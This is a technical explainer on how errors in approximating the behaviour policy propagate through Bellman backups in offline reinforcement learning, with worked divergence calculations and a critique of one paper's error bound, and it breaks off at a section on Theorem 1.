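# How errors in approximating the behaviour policy propagate through Bellman backups in offline reinforcement learning

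## Offline reinforcement learning and the cloned behaviour policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns to make sequences of decisions from numerical rewards. In the usual online setting, the agent acts, observes what happens and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm must learn a decision rule solely from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their outcomes. This suits problems where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. In *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) mention recommendation systems and health applications, where the logs may span years but a new decision rule is deployed only rarely, after extensive testing.

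The behaviour policy is the rule that chose the actions in the dataset. It is usually unavailable, so many offline algorithms fit a generative model to the data as a clone of the behaviour policy. They use this clone in the Bellman backup, the step that updates their estimates of how good each action is. The clone is never exact, and its errors enter the estimates through the backup.

### States, actions and the Bellman backup

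At each step the environment is in a state s (for a simulated walking robot, its joint angles and velocities). The agent takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s′. An offline dataset is a large collection of these transitions (s, a, r, s′). A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's goal is a high return, which is the sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37.

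The Q-function of a policy, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The return from s is the immediate reward plus the discounted return from s′, so Q-values at neighbouring steps constrain each other. The Bellman backup turns that constraint into an update. To evaluate a given policy π, the algorithm repeats

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ], where the environment produces s′ and π produces a′.

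To look for the best policy, it replaces the policy's action with the best available one:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ].

The right-hand side is the target. With exact expectations and a table that has one cell per state and action, repeated backups converge to the same table from any starting values, because if two tables differ by at most d in any cell, one backup leaves them differing by at most γd.

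Large problems need a neural network in place of the table. Training then becomes a regression in which the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards the target for each transition, computing the target with a slowly updated copy of the same network. When actions are continuous, such as motor torques, the algorithm cannot enumerate them to find the maximum. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second network, the actor, to output actions with high values under the Q-network, the critic.

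### Extrapolation error

A Q-network returns a value for any action, including actions that the dataset never shows in that state. Training provides no target for those actions, so their values depend on how the network fits the rest of the data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named the resulting mistake extrapolation error. The term also covers errors from having too few samples of what follows an action, and from a loss that weights transitions by how often they occur in the data instead of how often the new policy would meet them. Missing actions are the part that matters for a cloned behaviour policy.

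An online agent that overestimates an unfamiliar action tries it, gets a lower reward than expected and reduces the estimate. An offline agent can't try the action, so it never gets the reward that would correct the estimate. The maximum in the Bellman backup makes the error worse because it selects for overestimates. If a state has twenty unfamiliar actions, all truly worth 5, and the network's estimates range from 2 to 9, the target uses the 9.

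Fujimoto and colleagues showed how bad this problem can get using DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained an offline agent on each of three datasets: all the transitions from another agent's million steps of noisy training, the experience of an agent training at the same time, and a million transitions from an expert. The offline agent did far worse than the agent that collected the data in all three cases, even the second, where both agents used the same algorithm and the same transitions. The offline agent's value estimates were unstable or diverged. On the expert data, it quickly drifted to non-expert actions whose values the critic overestimated.

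The damage doesn't stay with the overrated action, because the backup copies it backwards in time. Suppose the critic overrates some action in s′ by 4, and the target picks that action. With γ = 0.99, the estimate for the preceding state and action rises by 3.96, even if the dataset covers that pair thoroughly. One step further back, the excess is 3.92. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, write this as an inequality. Let ζₖ(s, a) be the total error after k rounds and δₖ(s, a) the new error that round k's regression makes. Then

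ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of E[ ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′) ].

Each Bellman backup adds a new error to the discounted worst error at the next state. The new error should be large where data are missing, because training never reduces it there.

Two of their experiments fit this account. When they trained an actor-critic algorithm on expert data for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the returns were negative while the Q-values were large and positive. A bigger dataset did not help, so ordinary overfitting is a poor explanation. The same kind of unmodified algorithm often did well on data from a uniformly random policy, where no action is unfamiliar because all are equally probable.

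The natural remedy is to build targets only from actions that the dataset supports, which requires the algorithm to identify those actions.

### The behaviour policy and its clone

The support of the behaviour policy β(a|s) in a state is the set of actions to which it gives positive probability. Datasets rarely include β, and often no single policy produced them, because the logs combine the actions of several people or of successive versions of a program. Wu and colleagues therefore define β as the distribution of actions given the state in the dataset, which exists however many policies contributed. They then fit a clone, β̂, by maximum likelihood, choosing the model that gives the highest average log-probability to the recorded actions.

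Estimating β is hard because, with continuous states, a typical state occurs once in the data, with one action, and the model has to infer the rest of the distribution from similar states. *Expressive Value Learning for Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also starts by cloning an unknown policy, lists finite samples and imperfect optimisation as the sources of error. In *D4RL*, a public collection of offline datasets, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) add that the model class may not contain the behaviour policy. Examples include human demonstrations and their maze data, where the controller remembers which waypoints it has reached, so its action depends on more than the current state.

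Two numbers measure how far a clone is off in a given state. The cloning error is the total variation distance,

ε = ½ · Σ over a of | β̂(a|s) − β(a|s) |,

and the out-of-support mass ℓ is the probability that one action drawn from the clone lies outside the support of β. (For continuous actions, integrals replace the sums.) They can come apart. Say β goes left or right with probability 0.5 each. A clone that gives left 0.6 and right 0.4 has ε = 0.1 and ℓ = 0. A clone that gives left and right 0.45 each and puts 0.1 on going straight ahead also has ε = 0.1, but now ℓ = 0.1, and one sample in ten is an action for which the critic has no data. ℓ can never exceed ε.

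Researchers have used most of the standard generative models to clone the behaviour policy, and *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (Chen, Ganguly et al., 2024) surveys them. Five are relevant here, and they differ in how accurately they imitate the policy.

- A Gaussian policy outputs a mean and a spread for the action. It is cheap and has an explicit density, but only one peak. If half the recorded drivers swerve left around an obstacle and half swerve right, the peak sits on the obstacle.
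- A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an action into a short random code, and the decoder rebuilds the action from the code and the state. To sample, one draws a code from a standard normal distribution and decodes it. Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, object that the codes the encoder produces typically don't line up with that normal distribution, so the samples may cover the data badly.
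- An autoregressive model generates the action one dimension at a time, each conditional on the dimensions before it. Ghasemipour and colleagues chose this type, and cut each dimension into discrete bins.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from noisy copies of the recorded actions. It samples by starting from pure noise and denoising over a number of steps.
- A flow model learns a velocity field that carries noise to actions. Training draws a straight line from a noise sample to a recorded action and fits the velocity along that line (this is flow matching). Sampling follows the learned velocities from a fresh noise sample.

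Some uses of a clone need only samples from it, while others need its density β̂(a|s) at a particular action. Chae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, stress that a flow model provides both. A CVAE or diffusion model gives samples directly but only a bound on the density.

### Use (a): the clone supplies the candidate actions

Some methods use actions sampled from the clone directly in the Bellman target. The original example is batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), introduced in the paper by Fujimoto and colleagues that named extrapolation error. BCQ trains a CVAE as the clone, two Q-networks, and a small perturbation network that can shift each component of an action by at most Φ.

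1. Draw a batch of transitions (s, a, r, s′) from the dataset.
2. Update the clone. Encode (s, a), decode the code into a reconstruction of a, and reduce the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution.
3. At each next state s′, draw N actions from the clone.
4. Shift each of them with the perturbation network.
5. Score each shifted action with slowly updated copies of both Q-networks, and combine the two scores as λ times the smaller plus (1 − λ) times the larger.
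6. Take the highest combined score among the N actions, multiply it by γ and add r. This is the target.
7. Move both Q-networks towards the target.
8. Update the perturbation network so that its shifts raise the first Q-network's score for clone samples at s, then move the slow copies a little towards the current networks.

Step 5 penalises actions on which the two networks disagree. With λ = 0.75, an action that they score at 8 and 12 gets 9, and an action that they score at 9.5 and 9.7 gets 9.55, so the second is chosen even though one network scored the first much higher. When the trained agent acts, it again samples N actions, shifts them and takes the best. With N = 1 and no shift, the agent simply imitates the behaviour in the data. As N and Φ grow, BCQ approaches ordinary Q-learning.

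Fujimoto and colleagues prove a convergence result for a tabular version of BCQ, in which the maximum runs only over actions that appear in the dataset at s′. If the environment is deterministic and every next state in the dataset also appears as a starting state, unless it ends the episode, this version converges to the best policy that stays inside the data. The proof requires an exact check of whether an action appears in the dataset at a given state. The neural version uses the clone instead, and any out-of-support action the clone produces passes through steps 3 to 6 like any other. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that BCQ's CVAE can still produce out-of-dataset actions, whose Q-values are meaningless.

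Ghasemipour and colleagues stripped BCQ down by dropping the perturbation network. What remains is the max-over-N backup:

The Bellman backup draws n actions a′₁, …, a′ₙ independently from the cloned behaviour policy at the next state s′ and uses the largest of their Q-values in the target. The update is Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ · E[max{Q(s′, a′₁), …, Q(s′, a′ₙ)}].

When the backup takes the maximum over N actions sampled from the clone, N = 1 evaluates the clone itself. As N grows, the result approaches the value of the best policy within the clone's support. If that support is wider than that of the behaviour policy β, a large N makes the backup more likely to use actions outside β's support, because each extra sample is another chance to draw an action that the critic overrates. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore treat N as a regulariser and keep it small when they don't trust the clone.

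### Use (b): the clone anchors the actor

In this group the target takes its action from the actor, and the clone only limits how far the actor can stray. Wu and colleagues put the methods into one framework, behaviour-regularised actor-critic (BRAC). The actor maximises

E[ Q(s, a) ] − α · D( π(·|s), β̂(·|s) ),

where D is some measure of difference between distributions and α sets its weight. BRAC has a second variant, the value penalty, which also subtracts α · D inside the target at s′. There, the clone's errors enter the Q-function directly as well as through the actor.

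BEAR, the algorithm of Kumar and colleagues, is designed to keep the actor within the support of β without making it copy β's probabilities. If the behaviour policy is close to uniform, an actor that has to match it will act almost at random, even when the data would allow something much better. BEAR therefore keeps the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance computed from samples alone, below 0.05. It compares the actor's samples with those of a Gaussian clone whose outputs are squashed into the allowed range of actions. With only four or five samples per state, this distance barely separates a distribution from a uniform one over the same region, so in practice it constrains the region more than the probabilities. For the target, BEAR draws several actions from the actor and uses the one with the highest estimated value.

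Flow Q-Learning, by Park, Li and Levine (2025), uses a flow model as the anchor. The flow clone trains on the dataset alone and never sees a Q-value. A separate actor turns noise z into an action in a single pass, and its loss is

−Q(s, a) + α · ‖ a − a_clone ‖²,

where a is the actor's action and a_clone is what the flow clone makes of the same noise z. The critic's target uses one action from the actor. The reason for two networks is practical. Maximising Q through the many sampling steps of a flow is slow and often unstable, and a single-pass actor avoids it.

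A clone's error therefore affects the target less directly here than in use (a). An out-of-support sample from the clone pulls the actor towards it, but the error reaches the target only if the actor follows. The actor can also leave the support without any error in the clone, because the penalty is soft. Chae and colleagues note that when good actions are rare in the data, a weak penalty lets the actor choose overestimated actions, while a strong one makes it copy mostly mediocre ones.

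Some behaviour-regularised methods don't need a clone because they reward the actor for giving high probability to the recorded actions. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this as the standard form. Wu and colleagues also describe a way to estimate D with a discriminator network instead of a clone.

### Use (c): the clone shapes the critic's loss

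The remaining methods add a term to the critic's regression that deals with unfamiliar actions explicitly, and the clone determines what that term does.

In Mildly Conservative Q-Learning (MCQ), Lyu and colleagues use the clone to provide substitute targets. The ordinary part of the loss moves Q(s, a) towards a target whose next action comes from the actor. The extra part samples actions from the actor at states in the dataset and moves their Q-values towards the highest Q-value among N clone samples in the same state, without using a reward or next state. An unfamiliar action thus ends up with roughly the value of the best familiar one, which limits the harm it can do. Lyu and colleagues apply the extra term to all of the actor's samples, not just those the clone would classify as out of support, because the clone itself produces out-of-support actions.

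Flow Actor-Critic, from Chae and colleagues, does ask the clone. It trains a flow clone first, then computes a weight for each action the actor proposes:

w(s, a) = max( 0, 1 − β̂(a|s) / κ ).

The critic's loss includes a term proportional to w · Q, which pushes Q down wherever w is positive. The penalty is zero for actions whose density under the clone is at least κ, and it grows as the density falls from κ to zero. The threshold κ comes from the data, for example as the lowest density that the clone gives to any recorded action. Overestimating the density of an out-of-distribution action removes a penalty that should apply, while underestimating the density of an in-distribution action pushes down a value that needed no correction. The same clone also anchors the actor, as in Flow Q-Learning, so this algorithm combines uses (b) and (c).

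### D4RL and OGBench

Most of the experiments on these methods use two public benchmarks, both of which run in simulation.

D4RL contains datasets, typically of about a million steps, for robot locomotion, mazes, a robotic hand, a kitchen, traffic control and driving. The data come from partly trained policies, mixtures of policies, scripted planners and people. Fu and colleagues normalise each score as 100 × (score − random) / (expert − random), so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. In the AntMaze tasks, where a four-legged robot must reach a point in a maze, an episode earns 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise, so the score is effectively a success rate.

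Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) designed OGBench for agents that can pursue any goal on request. It has 85 datasets across 8 types of environment (mazes, ball dribbling, robot-arm manipulation and drawing). Its score is the percentage of attempts that reach the goal, without comparison to an expert. Work on ordinary offline reinforcement learning, such as *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), uses OGBench's single-task variants, which fix one goal and relabel the dataset with rewards for reaching it.

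## How a cloning error grows through repeated backups: a calculation

A clone can give the wrong probabilities to actions that the behaviour policy takes, or it can produce actions that the behaviour policy never takes. These two errors affect the Q-function very differently. The cloning error ε includes both, while the out-of-support mass ℓ includes only the second. The calculation below shows how large each effect can be. It uses illustrative numbers, not experimental results, with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, so every true Q-value lies between 0 and 100.

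### Wrong probabilities on supported actions

Suppose the clone samples only supported actions and the critic is accurate on all of them. With N = 1, repeated backups converge to Q_β̂, the Q-function of the clone. How far can Q_β̂ be from Q_β, the Q-function of the behaviour policy?

Both functions satisfy the Bellman equation with the same rewards and the same environment. Only the policy that picks the next action differs, so subtracting one equation from the other leaves

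Q_β̂(s, a) − Q_β(s, a) = γ · E over s′ of [ E_β̂ Q_β̂(s′, a′) − E_β Q_β(s′, a′) ].

Now add and subtract E_β̂ Q_β(s′, a′) inside the bracket, which splits it into two pieces. One piece is the clone's average of Q_β̂ − Q_β, which cannot exceed D, the largest gap between the two functions anywhere. The other compares two averages of the same function Q_β, one under the clone and one under the behaviour policy. Turning β into β̂ means moving a probability of ε from some actions to others. The average changes most if all of that probability moves from the worst action to the best, and then it changes by ε · span(Q), where span(Q) is the largest difference between the best and worst action in any one state. (The same step appears in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), which bounds the error of a learned simulator.) Together,

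D ≤ γ · ( D + ε · span(Q) ), and therefore D ≤ γ · ε · span(Q) / (1 − γ).

For ε = 0.01 and a span of 100, the bound is 99 on a scale that ends at 100. The inequality therefore allows a Q-function error of nearly the whole scale even when the clone puts 99% of its probability in the right place, so the bound is almost uninformative.

The bound is loose partly because of the span it assumes. In many tasks one bad action does little harm because the agent can recover, and if the best and worst action in a state never differ by more than 2, the bound drops from 99 to about 2. But even with a span of 100, no clone's error can reach 99. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this looseness to the recursion, which counts another ε of misplaced probability at every step. At ε = 0.01 the total reaches 1 after 100 steps, and the recursion keeps adding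 to it. They instead track the overlap between the two processes, which is at least (1 − ε)^t after t steps.

Their result concerns one policy in two slightly different environments. It carries over to two policies in one environment if each state-action pair counts as a state, because the rewards are then identical and only the move to the next pair differs. The largest possible gap becomes

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

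which is about 50 for the same numbers. Their example shows that a gap of this size can occur, and it translates easily. In some state, the action "stay" pays 1 and changes nothing, while "leave" pays 0 and leads to a place that pays 0 forever. A behaviour policy that leaves once in a million steps gives "stay" a value of almost exactly 100. A clone that leaves once in a hundred steps gives it a value of about 50.

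The correction hardly matters for very small errors, since both formulas give about 1 at ε = 0.0001. The span can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so the gap can grow with 1/(1 − γ)². In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu, Li and Yu (2020) find the same quadratic growth in the return that an imitator loses, and construct an example showing that the worst case does grow this fast.

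Q_β̂ is still the correct Q-function of the clone, though not of the policy that produced the data. In the staying-and-leaving example, an agent that followed the clone would earn about 50. Ghasemipour and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the max-over-N backup, which converges to the exact Q-function of the policy that draws N actions from the clone and takes the best.

A larger N also makes wrong probabilities matter less. Suppose the best action in some state has probability 0.10 under the behaviour policy but only 0.05 under the clone. With one draw, the clone is half as likely to find it. With 50 draws, the chance of finding it at least once is 92% under the clone and over 99% under the behaviour policy. In the staying-and-leaving example, ten draws practically always include "stay", and the estimate returns to 100. However, extra draws can't recover a supported action to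 which the clone gives zero probability.

### Actions outside the support

All of that assumed an accurate critic. For an action outside the support, the critic's value is only a guess.

One draw from the clone lies inside the support with probability 1 − ℓ, so all N draws do with probability (1 − ℓ)^N. The chance that at least one is unsupported is

p = 1 − (1 − ℓ)^N.

With ℓ = 0.01, p is 1% for one draw, 9.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. (Lyu and colleagues have a factor of the same shape, 1 − (1 − 2ε)^N, in one of their theorems.)

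To see what this does to the estimates, take an environment with a single state, in which every action pays 1 and leads back to the same state. Every action is then truly worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The critic overvalues the unsupported actions and initially puts them at 105. Let x be its estimate for the supported actions and G its guess for the unsupported ones. Each backup sets

x ← 1 + γ · [ (1 − p) · x + p · G ].

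For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the maximum selects the unsupported action whenever the clone samples it. It also assumes that all supported actions have equal value, so taking the best of several adds nothing, and that the network fits its targets exactly on supported actions, which real training does not achieve.

The outcome depends on what G does while x rises, since one network produces both numbers.

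If G stays at 105 regardless of x, the estimate can never exceed 105. It settles at 102.5 for N = 1 and 104.5 for N = 10. The critic's error spreads to the supported actions but doesn't grow.

Now let G stay a constant U = 5 above x. Writing B for the bias, x − 100, the backup becomes

Suppose the cloned policy chooses actions unsupported by the data with probability p, and the Q-function overestimates those actions by U more than it overestimates supported ones. Let B be the average overestimate for supported actions. If p and U stay fixed, each backup updates B ← γ · (B + p · U), which settles at B = γ · p · U / (1 − γ).

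That is about 5 for N = 1 and about 47 for N = 10. The formula holds beyond the one-state loop, in any environment that never terminates, provided p and U are the same in every state.

An overvaluation of this kind has the same effect as adding a false reward at each step, 0.05 for one sample and 0.47 for ten. About a hundred steps of this false reward add up to the bias. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) derives the general version, in which a learned Q-value equals the expected discounted sum of future rewards minus the errors left by each update.

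The remaining case is a guess that stays a fixed proportion above the other estimates, G = (1 + κ) · x. The backup is then x ← 1 + γ(1 + pκ) · x, and if it settles, it settles at

x = 1 / ( 1 − γ(1 + pκ) ).

Here the unsupported action raises the discount factor in the formula for the true value, 1/(1 − γ), from γ to γ(1 + pκ). With κ = 0.05, the initial guess is again 105, so all three cases start with the same error. The table gives the value at which the estimate settles in each case for ℓ = 0.01.

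| Draws N | Chance p of an unsupported action | Guess fixed at 105 | Guess always 5 above x | Guess always 5% above x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.010 | 102.5 | 105 | 105 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 104.5 | 147 | 190 |
| 20 | 0.182 | 104.7 | 190 | 1,014 |
| 22 | 0.198 | 104.8 | 198 | 5,534 |
| 23 | 0.206 | 104.8 | 202 | no limit |

No policy can earn more than 100 in this environment, so all of these estimates are impossible, but the backup has no step that would reject them.

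### The condition for divergence

In the proportional case the estimate grows without limit once γ(1 + pκ) reaches 1, that is, once

p · κ ≥ (1 − γ) / γ.

At γ = 0.99 the right-hand side is about 0.0101, so a 1% overestimate (κ = 0.01) can't cause divergence in the loop, even if the clone samples an unsupported action every time. At κ = 0.05, divergence requires p ≥ 0.202, which takes at least 23 draws. With ten times less mass outside the support (ℓ = 0.001), it takes at least 226 draws.

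The discount factor matters at least as much as the clone. At γ = 0.95, a 5% overvaluation never causes divergence, whatever N is. Divergence takes 11 draws at γ = 0.995 and 3 at γ = 0.999. Practitioners choose a γ close to 1 when rewards lie far in the future, so a given clone error does the most damage on those tasks.

Divergence in this loop is also slow, which makes it hard to recognise. Starting from x = 0, a thousand exact backups bring the estimate to about 640 with 20 draws and about 1,120 with 23 draws. The estimate with 20 draws will eventually settle at 1,014, while the one with 23 draws will never settle. Both are still rising at this point, so someone watching the training curves couldn't easily tell which one will stop.

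Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, give a reason to think something like the proportional guess can happen. When training raises the value of a recorded action, the network's output also changes for actions it has never trained on, and for some of them it changes by more than for the recorded action. The target then moves away faster than the estimate approaches it, so the next update has a larger gap to close. They call this self-excitation. For a single transition, their condition for divergence is that γ times the change at the next action exceeds the change at the recorded one. With p = 1, the loop's condition is the same, and 1 + κ is the ratio of the two changes.

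That ratio can be far above 1.05. In a two-layer network without normalisation, Yue and colleagues found that a change at one input produced a change about 4.5 times as large at a distant one. At κ = 3.5, the loop diverges with a single draw from the clone, even when ℓ = 0.003. When they added layer normalisation, which rescales the network's activations, the influence shrank with distance. They also trained agents on D4RL tasks at different discount factors, and those with larger discount factors diverged, which is consistent with the formula.

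Their analysis isn't a direct test of the loop, however, because it leaves out policy constraints and the slowly updated copy of the network, and the next action is the one the critic rates highest. They observed that this action usually ends up at the edge of the allowed range. A reasonable clone mostly samples near the recorded actions, where the influence should be weaker and κ smaller. The growth also has a different shape, since the loop grows exponentially past the threshold, while Yue and colleagues show that with Adam, the usual training algorithm, the Q-values grow as a power of the number of steps (the third power for their three-layer network).

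### Why the maximum selects errors

The loop assumed that the critic overvalues unsupported actions. But its estimates should be too low about as often as too high, at least at first, and one might hope that the errors cancel.

Critic errors that average to zero cancel when the backup samples one action, but not when it takes the maximum over several. Suppose the critic overvalues half of the out-of-support mass of 0.01 by 5 and undervalues the other half by 5. With N = 1, the two halves cancel in the average target, and the bias is zero. With N = 10, the undervalued actions almost never matter, because the maximum discards them unless all ten draws are undervalued. The overvalued actions win whenever one is drawn, which happens in 4.9% of backups. In the constant-offset version of the loop, the bias settles at about 24, which makes the estimate 24% too high.

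van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove a general version for a state where all m actions have the same true value. If the errors average zero and their mean square is C, the maximum exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). Four actions worth 100 with estimates of 97, 99, 101 and 103 have C = 5, so the theorem guarantees an overestimate of at least 1.3, and the actual one is 3. The theorem doesn't depend on where the errors come from. Noise, a poor fit and missing data all have the same effect.

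Underestimates do less harm because the maximum excludes them. If the critic values an unsupported action at 60 when it is worth 100, the backup uses one of the other samples, and the 60 does not affect the target. A supported action with too low a value is also excluded for a while, but training on its transitions in the dataset raises the value again. In contrast, the backup uses an overestimated unsupported action whenever it is sampled, and the dataset has no transitions that would correct its value.

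Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger rely on this asymmetry when they build the target from the smaller of two critics' values. They accept that the minimum may be too low, because underestimates tend not to spread. In the loop, taking the minimum reduces κ and U but can't remove them where both critics overestimate.

Taking the maximum does not always keep underestimates out of the target. With N = 1 there is no maximum to take, so an underestimate enters the target as easily as an overestimate. If the undervalued action is supported by the data and is the best available, the target falls to the value of the second-best action for as long as the error lasts.

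The loop's numbers would also change if its supported actions had unequal values. If the supported actions in a state range from 80 to 100 and the critic values an unsupported action at 95, the backup uses the unsupported action only if no supported sample is worth more than 95. A larger N makes that less likely, because the extra samples find better supported actions, and these also keep the backup from using the bad guess. The loop is a bad case in this respect because none of its supported actions is valued above the guess of 105.

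### Terminal states and isolated errors

Errors can accumulate indefinitely in this loop because it never ends. Most benchmark tasks have a final state, where the target is the reward alone. Ghasemipour and colleagues' target, for example, includes a flag that removes the Q-value term there. Errors can then accumulate only over the remaining steps. For a state 20 steps before the end, with ten draws and U = 5, the bias is about 8 instead of 47. In the proportional case, the estimate also stays finite, even past the threshold. With 23 draws, the estimate 20 steps from the end is 20.0, while the true value is 18.2.

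A terminal state therefore makes divergence impossible in this calculation, but the estimate can still be far too high if that state is many steps away. A thousand steps before the end, the same 23 draws give an estimate above 1,100 when the true value is 100.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) measures this kind of accumulation in a task without a clone. The agent moves through a line of states by choosing the correct one of two actions at each. A wrong choice sends it back to the start, and the episode ends at the last state. The dataset covers every state and action, so nothing is out of support and only the ordinary small errors of training can accumulate. The error in the learned Q-values still grew with distance from the end of the episode. Backing up values 64 steps at a time, which takes a sixty-fourth as many backups to cover the same distance, gave much smaller Q-value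 errors even though the error per update was similar.

A clone that errs in only a few states does even less damage. Suppose the single state is replaced by a circuit of 100 states, and the clone samples unsupported actions in only one of them. With ten draws and U = 5, the spurious reward of 0.47 is now added once per lap instead of at every step. The bias is at most 0.75, just before the bad state, and about 0.45 half a lap away. Divergence also becomes much harder, because the error must grow enough in one state to outweigh a whole lap of discounting. Even if the clone sampled an unsupported action on every visit to the bad state, κ would have to exceed 1.73, compared with about 0.01 for the one-state loop.

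In the circuit, the agent has no choice of route. When it does have a choice, a supported action that leads towards the bad state becomes overestimated, and the maximum favours it. The backup then evaluates a policy that visits the bad state more often than the behaviour policy did. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this in a small grid world where the goal is in the bottom-left corner, but the policy that collected the data mostly heads for the bottom-right. Unrestricted backups carried large errors from the sparsely covered region into the well-covered one. Backups that only evaluated the behaviour policy spread much less error, but they learned the values of a policy that goes to the wrong corner. Restricting the maximum to actions with enough support kept most of the error where it started and barely worsened the policy. The experiment could use the true support, whereas an algorithm with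 a fitted clone has to estimate it.

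## The error analysis of Wei and colleagues

Wei, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Offline Reinforcement Learning with Residual Generative Modeling*, studied how errors in the clone affect the learned Q-function, which they believed earlier work had neglected. They concluded that the error in the Q-function scales as |A|H², where |A| is the size of the action space and H is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode. If that were right, small cloning errors would make the Q-function very inaccurate in long tasks. They combined an older result about imitation with a recursion for the value error. The recursion is correct once one symbol is reinterpreted, but neither the |A| nor the H² follows from it.

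### From an imitation lemma to |A|H²

The older result appears in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, who credit it to an earlier paper by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose a policy trained to copy an expert picks a wrong action with probability m, averaged over the states that the expert visits. If each step has a cost between 0 and 1, the policy's expected total cost over H steps exceeds the expert's by at most H²m. The chance that the policy makes any mistake in the episode is at most Hm. After the first mistake, it may be in states that the expert never visited and that its training did not cover, and it can keep making mistakes for up to H steps.

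Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example in which mistakes do multiply this way. The predictor takes the previous output as its input. With m = 0.001 and 100 steps, it makes 0.1 mistakes on average if it always receives the correct previous output. If it uses its own previous output, one mistake spoils the outputs that follow, and their formula gives 4.7 mistakes.

Wei and colleagues apply the lemma to the clone, then turn to the Q-function. They define the value error as

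e(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Q_D(s, a),

where Q* is the "true" value function and Q_D is the one computed from the dataset. Write p*(s′|s, a) for the true probability of a next state, p_D(s′|s, a) for its frequency in the dataset, and g(a|s) = β̂(a|s) − β(a|s) for the clone's error on a single action. Their recursion is then

e(s, a) = Σ over s′ of [ p* − p_D ] · [ r + γ · Σ over a′ of (β + g) · Q_D(s′, a′) ]
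 + γ · Σ over s′ of p* · Σ over a′ of (β + g) · e(s′, a′).

The first line is the error that this step adds. The second line passes on the error from the next state.

In Theorem 1, Wei and colleagues let δ be the largest value of e over all possible datasets and η the largest value of g. They replace g with |A|η throughout and change the equals sign to "at least". From this they conclude that δ scales as |A|η. They then use the lemma to say that the clone's error scales as H², which gives them a δ that scales as |A|H².

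### The recursion compares the clone with itself

Q* normally denotes the Q-function of the optimal policy, and the main text appears to define it that way. The proof in the appendix starts from a different quantity, the value of one policy π in the real environment minus the value of the same π in the dataset's version of it. In the next line, Q* appears averaged over the actions of π, which is valid for the optimal Q-function only if π is optimal. Reading Q* as the Q-function of π makes the whole derivation consistent.

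With that reading, π is the clone, and e is the difference between the clone's value in the real environment and its value in an environment where next states occur exactly as often as they did in the data. The behaviour policy is no longer part of the comparison, and its probabilities appear in the formula only because β + g equals β̂. Fujimoto and colleagues had already derived the same recursion for an arbitrary policy in the paper that introduced BCQ.

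Every term that creates new error contains the factor p* − p_D. If the dataset's frequencies match the environment, the first line is zero everywhere and the second line has no error to propagate, so e is zero however inaccurate the clone is. In the earlier example of staying and leaving, a clone that left once in a hundred steps roughly halved the value of "stay", but the recursion assigns this clone an error of zero if the dataset records correctly where the two actions lead.

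Wei and colleagues nearly make this point when they note, without placing any condition on the clone, that e is zero in a finite, deterministic environment if the dataset contains every transition. Their claim that e is zero only in this case is too strong, because it is also zero in a stochastic environment if the transition frequencies in the dataset match the true probabilities. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, for the average error over the states a policy visits to be zero, the frequencies need to match only at the state-action pairs the policy reaches.

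### Actions that the dataset never shows

If an action was never taken in some state, p_D is zero divided by zero, so the recursion is undefined without a convention. Fujimoto and colleagues have each missing state-action pair lead to an extra terminal state, with a reward equal to the pair's initial Q-value. The learned value of a missing action is therefore its initial value.

Wei and colleagues leave this out, and with it the most direct way for a clone's error to enter the Q-function. Putting it back makes the recursion agree with the one-state loop calculated earlier, in which every action is truly worth 100. Let the clone sample a missing action 1% of the time, and let the initial value of that action be 105. Then e is −5 for the missing action, and for the supported actions it settles at

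e = −γ · 0.01 · 5 / ( 1 − 0.99γ ) ≈ −2.5,

which is the estimate of 102.5 that the loop gave for one draw and a fixed guess.

The convention still can't reproduce the loop's divergence, because in a table the initial value of a state-action pair missing from the data never changes. The analysis by Wei and colleagues uses no function approximation, so it doesn't cover the case where estimates for missing pairs rise with the other estimates.

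### Theorem 1

The value error is the true value minus the estimate from the dataset, so it is positive for underestimates and negative for overestimates, which are the main worry in offline reinforcement learning. Theorem 1 takes a supremum without an absolute value, so δ measures the worst underestimate.

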